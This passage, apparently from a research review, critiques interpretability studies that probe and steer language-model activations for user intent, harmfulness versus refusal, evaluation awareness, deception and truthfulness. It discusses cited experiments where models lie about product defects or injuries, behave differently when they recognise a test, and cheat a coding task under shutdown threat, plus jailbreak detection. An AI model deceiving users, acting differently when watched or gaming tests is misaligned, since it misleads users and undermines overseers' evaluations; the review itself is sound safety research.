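In all these messages, the sender more or less states the intent, so the model has little to infer. In Kwon's harder test, the sender only implies it, by describing the object as either "a birthday present for my mom", which suggests a wish for some appreciation, or "going in my portfolio", which suggests that scrutiny is welcome. Probes identified the intent with an accuracy of 0.87 to 0.95 in the same six models, compared with 0.65 for the word baseline.

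| What the sender wants | How the model can tell | Probe accuracy | Word baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition or evaluation | Stated | 1.00 | 0.46–0.48 |
| Recognition or evaluation, with a request on both sides | Stated | 0.96–1.00 | 0.69 |
| To vent or to solve a problem | Stated | 0.97–1.00 | 0.79 |
| Recognition or evaluation | Inferred | 0.87–0.95 | 0.65 |
| Support or practical help | Inferred | 0.71–0.86 | 0.57 |

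The results for inferred intent are less clear-cut, but they matter more for deciding whether a model infers something that isn't stated in the text. The support-or-help messages are especially useful because their vocabulary reveals so little about intent. The probe's advantage on these messages is substantial, at 14 to 29 percentage points, but the probe is far from perfect.

A present for one's mother is also a warmer subject than a portfolio, so a probe might get the intent right by detecting only warmth. To separate the two, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each intent, with the sender wanting either recognition or evaluation. (A message about a present for a mother who restores furniture for a living could be warm but call for evaluation.) Kwon then trained a probe only on the warm messages, so that warmth couldn't distinguish them. If the probe learned to detect intent instead,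 it should also work on the neutral messages.

It did, with an accuracy of 0.83 in Qwen 3B but only 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. Training on neutral messages and testing on warm ones gave 0.75 to 0.80. The directions for intent and warmth had a cosine similarity of 0.08 to 0.16. Warmth therefore can't fully explain the results, at least in Qwen. But these accuracies are well below the original probes' 0.87 to 0.95, so those probes may have got some of their accuracy from warmth or other features of the settings. Kwon doesn't give a word baseline for the transfer test, which makes the 0.63 especially hard to interpret.

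As with emotions, a model could associate presents with praise and portfolios with criticism without working out what a particular sender wants. Crossing intent with warmth only partly addresses this possibility. Kwon also applied a probe trained on stated intent to 23 other messages, and it classified all of them correctly, though one of them, "six months sober today, wanted to tell someone", comes close to stating the wish. It is encouraging that the probe works on such different messages, but there are few of them, and Kwon wrote them all.

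### Steering towards recognition

Although the probe identified stated intent perfectly, Qwen 3B often didn't act on it. When the sender wanted recognition, only 65% of replies acknowledged the work without offering feedback, which was Kwon's standard for an appropriate reply. The rest offered unrequested criticism or suggestions. Kwon scored the replies using a list of feedback phrases, and the scores matched the majority verdict of three human raters on 88% of a sample of 60.

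In the experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues, probe readings just before a reply largely reflected what the model was about to write. Here, the probe identified the sender's intent even when the reply went against that intent, so it can't have been detecting the planned reply alone.

Kwon first tried to correct the replies by adding the difference of means at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate. This failed, and stronger doses tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Kwon then switched to the weights of a logistic classifier and searched for a layer where adding them worked. At layer 30, the share of appropriate replies rose from 65% to 82% at a dose of 0.5 and to 98% at 1.0, but at 1.5 the text became incoherent. For comparison, an explicit instruction in the prompt raised the share to 93%, while a vague reminder to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

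Kwon suggests that the difference of means failed because it was entangled with the model's habit of offering feedback, but acknowledges that the comparison can't show this because the method and the layer changed together. A later sweep over layers suggests that the layer was the problem. Kwon's standard procedure uses logistic weights at whichever layer is steered. In the sweep, steering at layer 24 gave 67% appropriate replies, hardly more than no steering, while layer 28 gave 100%. The difference of means might also have worked at layer 28. In Im and Li's comparison, it steered better than a classifier's weights did.

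At a dose of 1.0, the added vector is as long as the average activation at that layer, enough to turn an activation of that length by 45 degrees if the two are at right angles. Such a large disturbance might change the replies whatever its direction. Kwon therefore steered 24 messages towards evaluation and then towards recognition, and counted how many more replies offered feedback when steered towards evaluation. On Qwen 3B, the difference was 14 for the real vector (17 replies against 3). The largest difference either way was 13 among 48 random directions of the same length, and 10 among 12 directions fitted to shuffled labels. On Qwen 7B, the corresponding differences were 16, 15 and 10.

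The real vector came first on both models, but it beat the best random direction by only one reply. It also had an advantage, because Kwon had chosen the layer at which it worked well and tested the random directions only there. On Llama 8B, the real vector merely tied with the random ones in short replies, though it beat them by 7 to 3 in longer ones. On Qwen 3B the pattern was reversed: in longer replies, the model drifted back to offering feedback, and the real vector's difference fell to 4, below the random maximum of 12. (Other kinds of comparison vector are the subject of a later section.)

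When Kwon chose the layer and dose using half of the objects and tested on the other half, appropriate replies still rose from 70% to 100% on Qwen 3B and from 53% to 87% on Llama 8B, so the search for a layer doesn't explain the improvement itself. For the other four models, Kwon chose the layer on the same messages used to measure the effect. Three of the six models had little room to improve, since 82% to 93% of their replies were already appropriate without steering.

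### Did steering change the intent or just the reply?

Kwon concludes that models represent a sender's intent several layers before they use it, because the probe's accuracy peaked at an earlier layer than the one where steering became effective. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports the opposite order in models that handle several kinds of input, where steering usually works best at layers before the probe's accuracy peaks. Kwon also accepts that a gap between the two could be an ordinary effect of depth.

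Steering at a late layer is also hard to interpret, because the vector acts close to the model's output and might change the reply without changing what the model infers the sender wants. On Qwen 3B, steering began to work at layer 28, the same layer at which words of acknowledgement suddenly became likely when Kwon decoded the activations. At least on Qwen 7B, the vector does more than insert "Congratulations", since it made just as much difference to feedback when Kwon ignored the first sentence of every reply. But it could still encode something like "respond without criticism".

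Kwon tested this by adding the recognition vector to messages whose senders had asked for blunt criticism. On the two smaller Qwen models, the share of replies that offered feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12%. On Llama 8B, it fell from 68% to 42%. Kwon interprets this as the added intent overriding the request. A vector that only suppressed feedback would produce the same result and be just as bad for a user who wanted criticism.

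Against this alternative, Kwon notes that the vector is nearly at right angles to a direction that separates replies with feedback from replies without it, with cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.13. But Wang, Engels and colleagues trained vectors from different random starting points that had the same effect despite having little similarity to each other. A more direct test would be to ask the steered model what the sender wanted. If the vector changes how the model represents the sender's intent, the answer should change from criticism to recognition, even though answering doesn't require the model to withhold feedback.

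None of the steering tests that passed the random-direction control involved unstated intent. Kwon tried steering on the support-or-help messages, but the strongest random direction changed the replies more than the learned vector did, by 19 versus 6 on Qwen 3B and 16 versus 11 on Phi-3.5. On the 23 hand-written messages, steering raised appropriate replies from 62% to 100%, but Kwon reports no random-direction control for that test. The evidence that models infer unstated intent therefore comes almost entirely from reading experiments.

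### Harmful intent and harmful topics

Developers care most about whether the person asking intends to cause harm, and the same request can come with or without that intent. For example, a message that ends "How much dark chocolate is dangerous for a 10 kg dog?" might begin with "My dog got into the baking cupboard while I was out" or "My neighbour's dog barks all night and I've had enough." An identical-ending test of harmful intent would use many such pairs, with held-out wordings as in Kwon's experiment.

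Most research on harmful-intent directions instead compares lists of harmful requests with lists of ordinary ones. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) points out that when researchers draw the two lists independently, the malicious prompts may also be more technical or more specific, or concern different tasks. Its prompt sets keep the task, the type of harm and the level of detail fixed and vary the stated purpose from benign through ambiguous to malicious. The benchmark scores models' replies, not their activations, but its prompts would make a better contrast set than the usual lists.

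One experiment keeps a harmful request fixed and changes what comes before it. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) studies assistants that retrieve memories of earlier conversations with a user. In Qwen3 8B, adding these memories moved harmful requests towards the benign end of an axis that separates a standard list of harmful prompts from a standard list of ordinary ones. The paper describes the shift as the model coming to see the request as more legitimate. The model may have used the memories to infer that the user meant well, but any friendly personal text could also make a prompt more like those on the ordinary list, even if the text had no bearing on the request.

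### Twelve models and several "intent directions"

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for a harmful-intent direction in 12 small models. The models came from four families, each in three versions: before instruction tuning, after it, and after someone had edited the weights to remove refusal. Llorente-Saguer fitted each direction on 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection.

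In the raw lists, every harmful request from AdvBench ended in a full stop and almost no harmless instruction from Alpaca did, so punctuation alone separated them with an AUROC above 0.99. After Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation, the best directions still reached 0.982 on average, and the plain difference of means reached 0.975. The directions also transferred to harmful requests from two other collections. When the harmless requests were chosen to superficially resemble harmful ones, the AUROC remained at 0.975 or above.

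That last result makes it unlikely that the directions respond only to alarming words, but it doesn't show that they respond to intent. The requests that resemble harmful ones are for harmless things, so a direction that tracked whether the requested task was dangerous would do just as well. Such a direction would give both versions of the chocolate question the same score. The study's baselines, such as a random direction and how improbable the text was under the model, don't measure how much vocabulary contributes to the scores.

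Directions with high AUROCs can still miss many harmful requests when few false alarms are allowed. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, the best directions caught 80% of harmful ones on average, and the difference of means caught 71%.

Llorente-Saguer turned each prompt into one list of numbers in two ways. One method takes the activation at the last token, after the markers that end the user's turn. The other, called max-pooling, takes, for each number in the list, the highest value across all tokens. At the same layer in the four instruction-tuned models, the two methods gave directions that were 73 degrees apart on average, a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Each direction still classified well on activations prepared by the other method, with AUROCs of 0.91 to almost 1.00.

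Suppose that each activation consists of two numbers, and that harmful requests average (2, 2) and harmless ones (0, 0), with little variation within each group. Either number alone separates the groups, although the two directions are at right angles. If the model's later layers use only the first number, adding to the second will not change the model's behavior, even though the second number classifies requests just as well.

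Llorente-Saguer nevertheless argues that the signal is concentrated along one direction within each method. After the difference of means was removed from the max-pooled activations, a newly fitted direction had an average AUROC of only 0.598. But this drop can't show that there was only one good direction to begin with, because much of it follows from the removal itself. Removing the difference of means makes the two groups' averages equal, so no weighted sum of the activation values can have a higher average in one group than in the other. In the two-number example, the refitted direction would also fail, although both original numbers had worked perfectly.

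Removing the last-token direction from the max-pooled activations, by contrast, changed the AUROC by no more than 0.02. Llorente-Saguer concludes that each method finds a "protocol-specific direction", which may not be the feature the model uses. The study includes no steering, so it doesn't show whether either direction affects behaviour. Max-pooling also combines values from different tokens into a vector that may never occur in the model at any single token.

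The phrase "the intent direction" is therefore misleading, because at least two directions fit the description and the data used to find them didn't vary intent while keeping the task fixed. A more accurate label would be something like "the direction that separates AdvBench from Alpaca at the last token of layer 12". That would make readers less likely to assume that a monitor built on one direction detects the same thing that steering with another changes. Even with a fixed method, the direction can change. In the Gemma family, instruction tuning rotated the max-pooled direction by 73 degrees, and the old direction then caught 18% of harmful requests at the 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 75% for a newly fitted one.

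### Harmfulness and refusal

The two extraction methods may have produced different directions because they pick up different properties. Researchers commonly extract a refusal direction at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to refuse or comply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, had already found that activations at different tokens carry different information about a request.

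One study compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few formatting tokens later. Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the study separated harmfulness from refusal by looking at the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the end of the instruction, activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for other accepted requests. Likewise, activations for refused harmless requests were closer to those for other harmless requests at the end of the instruction, and to those for other refused requests at the end of the prompt. The model thus seems to represent the harmfulness of a request first and its own decision a few tokens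 later.

Zhao and colleagues then built a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Steering with either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals couldn't show whether the directions did different things. The researchers needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to opposite outputs.

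One experiment appended a question to the user's prompt, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For a request about making a cake, the unsteered model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed such answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left them at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the unsteered model answered "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed that answer to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction.

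This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction doesn't work just by promoting certain words. It makes the model write an apology where it would otherwise give a recipe, and "Certainly" when it has to judge the recipe. A direction for refusal words would have produced "No" in the second case, and a direction for agreement would not have produced refusals in the first. Both outputs are appropriate if the request is harmful. Kwon's recognition vector still needs this kind of test.

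The refusal direction looks much more like a direction for words. A reader commenting on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a post about the work, objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusal, because refusing means declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction probably directly elicits words that express refusal, which is shallower than true refusal. They expected that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the steered model would sometimes decline and sometimes still give a negative answer.

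Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, seem to exploit the separation between harmfulness and refusal. They produced low refusal readings, but harmfulness readings often remained high. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a detector from the harmfulness readings. On Qwen 2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for the purpose. Consistent with this separation, Llorente-Saguer found that removing refusal from a model's weights changed the AUROC for detecting harmful requests by no more than 0.003.

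*HARC* (2026) later supported the distinction. It reports the same structure in five model families, but the similarity between the two directions varies by layer, and in Llama 3.1 8B they differ most in the late layers. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions may vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. A harmfulness direction averaged over all categories may therefore mix several kinds of harm, in proportions that depend on the contrast set.

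*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines which information a refusal depends on, using 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3 7B. Reblitz-Richardson built a set of directions for moral content by contrasting moral with neutral texts, then used activation patching to copy more and more of this content from one request in a pair to the other. The model's moral judgements kept changing as the patch grew, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction could produce. Roughly three quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral content. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, refusal seemed to draw on moral content more broadly.

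A model can therefore refuse a request without using much of what it represents about right and wrong, so a refusal vector shouldn't be mistaken for a vector of wrongful intent. The harmfulness direction more plausibly encodes a judgement about the request, but Zhao and colleagues tested it by asking whether the prompt could cause harm. For the chocolate question, the correct answer is yes whether the dog's owner or an angry neighbour is asking. A test for harmful intent would have to ask what the user was trying to do, and steering with the harmfulness direction might not change that answer. Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that harm readings also depend on how plainly a request is worded, even when its intent stays the same.

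## Reading experiments in which format or wording explains the signal

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. The model usually has to infer this, as it does the intent behind a request, because the prompt doesn't state it. Developers care because safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved better whenever it recognised one. Several groups have looked for evaluation awareness in activations, using probes that separate test prompts from ordinary requests. But test prompts often have a distinctive format, such as a question followed by four lettered options, so a probe can separate them by format alone.

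### Crossing tests with formats

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a two-by-two design to separate a prompt's source (a test or real use) from its format (benchmark or casual). The tests in benchmark format are questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. The real requests in casual format are opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats. To get real requests in benchmark format, Devbunova had a language model rewrite ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of dialogue reasoning, stand in for tests in casual format.

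Devbunova trained a standard probe on only two of these sets, benchmark questions and casual user messages, after matching their lengths. A second probe was trained on all four sets, so that format no longer predicted the label. Both probes used the last token's activation in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
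|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines of MuTual dialogues | Test | 0% | 100% |
| ShareGPT messages | Real use | 0% | 0% |
| ShareGPT messages in benchmark format | Real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications followed the format in every row. When Devbunova had user messages rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, so formal language was not the reason.

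This is strong evidence about the probe but weaker evidence about the model. A person who saw a question with four lettered options would also guess that it came from an exam, and a model could infer from the options that somebody is testing it. The standard probe would give the same scores whether the model made that inference or only registered the options.

The MuTual set is the weakest part of the design. MuTual tests reasoning about a whole dialogue, and an opening line on its own contains neither the task nor any sign of a test. The standard probe's 0% on these lines may therefore be correct for the text it was given. The second probe's 100% is also unlikely to come from recognising a test. That probe more likely learned features of MuTual lines, such as their shorter length compared with the other prompts. Devbunova tested it on a held-out fifth of the same four datasets, where recognising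 each dataset would be enough to classify the prompts correctly.

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned to identify the context once format no longer revealed it. Yet the probe classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as tests. Those prompts are written as user requests, so the model may not represent them as tests either, but the result doesn't support the idea that the probe learned a general concept of testing.

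Better stand-in prompts would need to indicate the context through something other than layout. For example, a teacher might paste in a quiz question and ask whether the answer key is right, which is real use in benchmark format. A casual message might contain an implausibly convenient temptation, such as a stranger's bank password in the first line, which could make a reader suspect a test.

### Matched pairs that name the test

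To control for format, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (August 2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a difference-of-means vector from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, introduced by a line such as "You are talking to a real user" in one and "You are talking to an AI evaluator" in the other. They then used the vector to score 100 real messages from the WildChat collection and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In all six models, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, but it fell below chance at several other layers, especially in the Olmo models.

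Both sides of each matched pair share a layout, so the format objection doesn't apply to the vector's construction. But the wording that names a test differs in every pair. As with the happy and sad chefs, the contrast therefore can't distinguish the property from the words for it. A bag-of-words baseline could separate these pairs perfectly.

The vector's success on MASK suggests that it encodes more than the word "evaluator", since benchmark prompts need not contain that word. But only the training pairs were matched. As Heidari and colleagues acknowledge, MASK and WildChat prompts also differ in topic, style and length, so the original objection still applies to the test data. If the phrase "AI evaluator" moves activations slightly towards formal, carefully constructed text, the vector would separate MASK from WildChat without representing a test. Heidari and colleagues ran a control with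 random directions and concluded that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness, but there is no particular reason to expect a random direction to track formality, so the control does not rule out this explanation.

Another language model judged whether replies to MASK prompts showed any awareness of a test. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's replies, and in four of the six models the vector's readings predicted the judge's scores no better than random directions did. Steering towards the evaluation side raised the average score by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The vector may make the model suspect a test, or it may encode only the vocabulary of evaluation, which would also make the model write about evaluators.

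*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how much a vector depends on the wording of the prompts used to make it. Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six of ordinary use, paired them in all 36 ways, and wrapped each pair around identical tasks. Two vectors made with the same announcements but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different announcements, the average similarity was 0.37. Only 27% of the variance in the vectors was common to all the wordings, while 40% was specific to the announcement of a test and 32% to the announcement of ordinary use. The common part could be a representation of being tested, or it could reflect vocabulary that the announcements share.

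The wording determined whether larger models appeared more aware of tests. Across four Qwen 2.5 models, one combination of wordings gave a correlation of 0.94 between model size and the probe's score. Rewording only the announcement of ordinary use changed the correlation to −0.82. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends, and both results fall within the range Noël found. Four models is a small sample for a correlation, but the trend for each wording was similar on separate halves of the test items.

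The test set used in those studies can also be separated almost entirely by wording. It contrasts synthetic multiple-choice questions with real user requests, and Noël's bag-of-words baseline told them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. To see how well a meaningless direction would do, Noël kept the published method but randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as the positive example. The studies report the layer where the AUROC is furthest from 0.5, whether above or below, so any direction has dozens of chances to score well. Measured this way, the meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the published score corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69, and the meaningless directions averaged 0.70 to 0.72.

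Noël doesn't claim that models fail to represent being tested. As a remedy, the paper proposes building vectors from many wordings. About nine would be needed even on favourable assumptions about how much models differ. This would reduce the influence of any one announcement's wording, but it wouldn't remove vocabulary that all test announcements share.

### Lying on instruction and lying by choice

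Deception vectors have a similar weakness when they come from instructions. Researchers can conveniently build a contrast set by telling the model to lie in one group of prompts and to be honest in the other. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on instructions of this kind in *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*. The two groups differ both in whether the model deceives and in whether it is obeying an order to deceive. A vector for obedience to the word "lie" would separate them perfectly and might miss a model that hides its own mistakes without being told to.

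Two models lied more often when instructed to lie than when lying was merely useful. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), instruction raised the rate from 9% to 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 53% to 86% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The instructed prompts also gave the models a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction alone may not account for the whole increase.

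*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the activations of Llama 3.1 70B during instructed and uninstructed deception. The instructed prompts give the model a role and a fact, then tell it to answer honestly or to deceive by fabrication or omission. The uninstructed prompts give it a motive to deceive but no instruction to do so. In one, the model compiles a factory's safety logs and has been told that reporting an injury will bring heavy fines, and a user asks about the injury. A language-model judge classified the replies to the uninstructed prompts as honest or deceptive.

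Probes trained on uninstructed replies classified instructed ones with 98% accuracy. Probes trained on instructed replies reached 89% on uninstructed ones with the best combination of token positions. Vectors taken from the two kinds of reply overlapped only partly, with cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. A vector that encoded only obedience would not transfer like this. But when used to classify the type of deception, the probe trained on instructed replies correctly labelled only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions.

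But at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the two kinds of vector were almost at right angles, with similarities of 0.05 and 0.01. One would expect this if the instructed vector at that point mostly encodes the instruction.

The steering results don't settle whether the vector encodes deception or the instruction to deceive. Adding the instructed vector from the last prompt token to uninstructed prompts raised the judge's fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, compared with 46 for the uninstructed vector. Luikham suggests that instructed deception leaves a stronger trace in the model. But if the vector encodes an instruction to fabricate, adding it amounts to giving that instruction. Subtracting the instructed vector for omission lowered the omission score from 50 to 17, while random vectors left it between 45 and 60. However, the honest prompts in the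 contrast set contain an instruction to answer honestly, so subtracting the vector may amount to giving that instruction. Prompts where the model is told to lie but tells the truth anyway would be more informative, because they separate the instruction from the lie.

In *Caught and Corrected*, a July 2026 post, Glover studied deception without telling the models to lie. In each of 48 scenarios, a model encounters an inconvenient fact, such as a defect in a product it is selling, and someone asks about it. Another language model graded about 6,900 replies, and Glover subtracted the average activation over honest replies from the average over deceptive ones. In four models, the resulting vector separated honest from deceptive replies to the same scenario with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97, on scenarios not used to build it. A probe using only reply length scored 0.58 to 0.68.

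Glover then told the models to conceal the problem and steered them with the vector reversed. The share of honest replies rose from at most 7% to between 77% and 99%, while a written request for honesty produced at most 11%. The vector was built without the word "lie", so obedience to that word can't explain it. This is good evidence against the obedience reading for vectors made this way.

Another cue may have taken its place. Every scenario involves an inconvenient fact, so honest replies contain bad news and deceptive ones are reassuring. A vector for bad news would fit the data nearly as well as one for honesty. One of Glover's examples suggests as much. The battery loses about 40% of its capacity in six months, but the steered model told the customer that it "degrades completely" and was "unfixable". The grader scored this reply as entirely honest. Scenarios with good news would test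 this explanation. If the battery were sound and the steered model still reported a defect, the vector would not be an honesty vector.

The graders could not check everything that the label "deceptive" implies. In both experiments, the prompt states the relevant fact, so a false reply is unlikely to come from ignorance. But Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that telling strategic deception from simpler behaviour requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, which the evidence may not settle for current models. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) similarly requires that the prospect of misleading the listener contribute to the model's choice of answer. A model playing a sales assistant might instead be imitating the way salespeople talk.

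### Truth directions that reverse during a conversation

A direction that passes initial tests can still change meaning during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly using Gemma 3 27B. They appended "Yes" and "No" in turn to each factual question, recorded the activation at the answer, and trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones. The probe worked well on new questions. But after they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few deliberately wrong answers, the probe scored false answers as true.

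One explanation is that the probe had learned which answer was appropriate rather than which was true. For an assistant trained to be accurate, the appropriate answer is normally the true one, so ordinary questions can't separate the two. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on both normal and opposite-day examples, which required a direction that worked for both.

This more robust direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one scripted conversation, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claims to be a god. Afterwards, the probe still ranked the answers to basic science questions correctly but ranked false answers about chakras above true ones. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to 0%. Gemma hadn't written this script, so having it in context was enough to produce these changes. In another script, two models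 argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings shifted back and forth depending on which one was speaking.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play. The direction would then represent something like what the current character would assert, which matches the truth as long as the character is a factual assistant. Science fiction stories in the context had much less effect, which fits this account because the model was telling a story, not speaking as a character. The evidence covers only a few conversations. The chakra questions are the better test because questions about a model's consciousness have no agreed answers. A 12B version of Gemma showed similar reversals, but a 4B version changed little.

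The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues made a different vector from activations just before the answer, and it pushed the model towards "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same vector pushed the model towards "No" on questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still pushed towards "Yes" on questions about consciousness. Bigelow and colleagues' formula doesn't allow for the reversal.

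### Reasoning features that respond to "wait"

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that researchers who use sparse autoencoders to look for reasoning features will tend to find features for the vocabulary of reasoning. So if a difference of means combines reasoning with its vocabulary, an autoencoder may not separate the two.

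Their argument uses a deliberately simple model. Written-out reasoning contains stable cues such as "wait" and "let's", while the reasoning varies from one problem to the next. Suppose the cue contributes 1 along a single direction, and the reasoning contributes a vector of length about 1 spread over a hundred directions, or roughly 0.1 along each. A sparse autoencoder is penalized for every feature it uses. In this model, the penalty shrinks each contribution by a fixed amount and drops any that reach zero. If that amount is 0.3, the cue shrinks to 0.7 and nearly all of the reasoning is dropped, although the two were equally large before the penalty.

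To test real features, Ma and colleagues selected the 100 that differed most between texts containing worked reasoning and general web text. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the words or phrases most associated with it into the web text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the features responded at least weakly. In the 14 combinations covered by the main results, 23% to 66% responded strongly. One of the two reasoning datasets consists entirely of mathematics problems, so some of the selected features may represent mathematics rather than reasoning.

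Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 features that didn't respond to inserted words. The model guessed what each feature detected, then tested the guess by writing texts that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't activate it. It classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of textbook explanations.

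The insertion results are more convincing than the counterexample search, which ran for up to ten rounds and can expose flaws even in a feature that tracks reasoning fairly well. Since none of the 248 features passed, it is unclear whether any feature could. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning may be spread over many features, which a test of single features would miss. Still, their theory suggests that cleaning up steering vectors with sparse autoencoders, as Zhao, Wu and colleagues did, could increase the share of surface cues.

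### Holding out whole conditions

Most of these probes did well on examples kept out of their training data, which is to be expected because examples held out at random contain the same cues as the rest. If every test in the training data has lettered options, so will every test in the held-out data, and a probe that detects lettered options will score perfectly on both.

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 post by an independent researcher, tested whether probes could predict when Gemma 2 2B would cheat on a coding task. Under threat of shutdown, the model had one last attempt at a task that it couldn't solve honestly but could fake passing. The 17 conditions used different versions of the task and different emotion vectors. The researcher trained the probes on the activation at the end of the prompt. Their AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90 when the researcher split examples from all conditions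 at random between training and testing, but 0.49 to 0.52, about chance, when the researcher held out one whole condition at a time.

The proposed explanation is that the probes had learned to recognise the conditions, which had very different rates of cheating. If the model cheated 90% of the time in one condition and 10% in another of equal size, a probe that recognised only the condition would have an AUROC of 0.90. The actual rates ranged from 0% to 56%, which by the same calculation would give such a probe about 0.75. Recognising the condition may therefore not account for the entire original score, but whatever else the probes had learned didn't carry over to new conditions either. The experiment used one small model, and the two language-model judges agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating, so it is better evidence about how to test probes than about how models decide to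 cheat.

The AUROC in Glover's deception results compares replies only with other replies to the same scenario, so knowing which scenarios produce more lies doesn't raise the score. Kwon's held-out wordings were a similar control for intent.

Testing a probe on a held-out condition can reveal that it relies on a cue only if the cue stops predicting the property in that condition. If an evaluation probe were trained on MMLU and ARC and tested on another multiple-choice benchmark, the whole test dataset would be new, but it would still have lettered options. Holding out some of Glover's scenarios has the same problem, because honesty still coincides with bad news in the held-out ones. A guilt probe trained on stories about theft and tested on stories about medical errors could pass by detecting remorse if the culprits were the only characters who felt terrible in both kinds of story.

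## Steering experiments: comparing a vector with its rivals

Suppose that adding a guilt vector makes a model more likely to recommend dismissing a nurse. The change might come from guilt, from the size of the disturbance, or from a general push towards disapproval that an anger vector would also produce. Researchers distinguish between these explanations by adding other vectors and comparing the results.

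### What each control rules out

| Comparison | What beating it rules out | What could still explain the change |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | The model would have answered that way anyway | Any large disturbance of the activations |
| Random vector of equal length | The size of the disturbance | Anything in the texts or the recipe |
| Vector from shuffled labels | The texts and the recipe, apart from the labels | Any cue that goes with the labels |
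| Vector for a suspected cue | That cue | Other cues and neighbouring concepts |
| Vector built the same way for a competing concept | Whatever the two constructions share | Cues that belong to only one of the concepts |

Steering vectors often shift a model's behaviour far more than random vectors do. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four chat models on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and compared steering vectors with random vectors of the same length at 109 settings. The steering vectors shifted the probability of the matching answer by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, while the random vectors' average shift was close to zero.

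Matching random vectors to the real one by length is crude, because a model may be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. Raj therefore also adjusted the strength of each random vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The average effect of these random vectors was also close to zero.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) matched disruption in the same way for a vector meant to stop Qwen3 14B from agreeing with mistaken users. None of 320 random vectors had as large an effect, though on average they produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect. But vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real one produced 73% of its effect and would also have beaten most of the random vectors. Beating random vectors therefore shows that direction matters, but not that the researchers found the right direction. Venkatesh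 and Kurapath likewise found that adding a component at right angles to a vector usually made little difference to the output, even on new topics and in new genres.

To make a shuffled vector, researchers keep the original pairs but choose at random which member of each pair counts as the positive example. Shuffling can fail to remove the property and leave the original vector almost intact. If every pair differed by the same amount in the same direction, shuffling would only change how many copies of that difference are added and how many are subtracted. Unless the copies cancelled completely, rescaling the result to the usual length would give either the original vector or its reverse.

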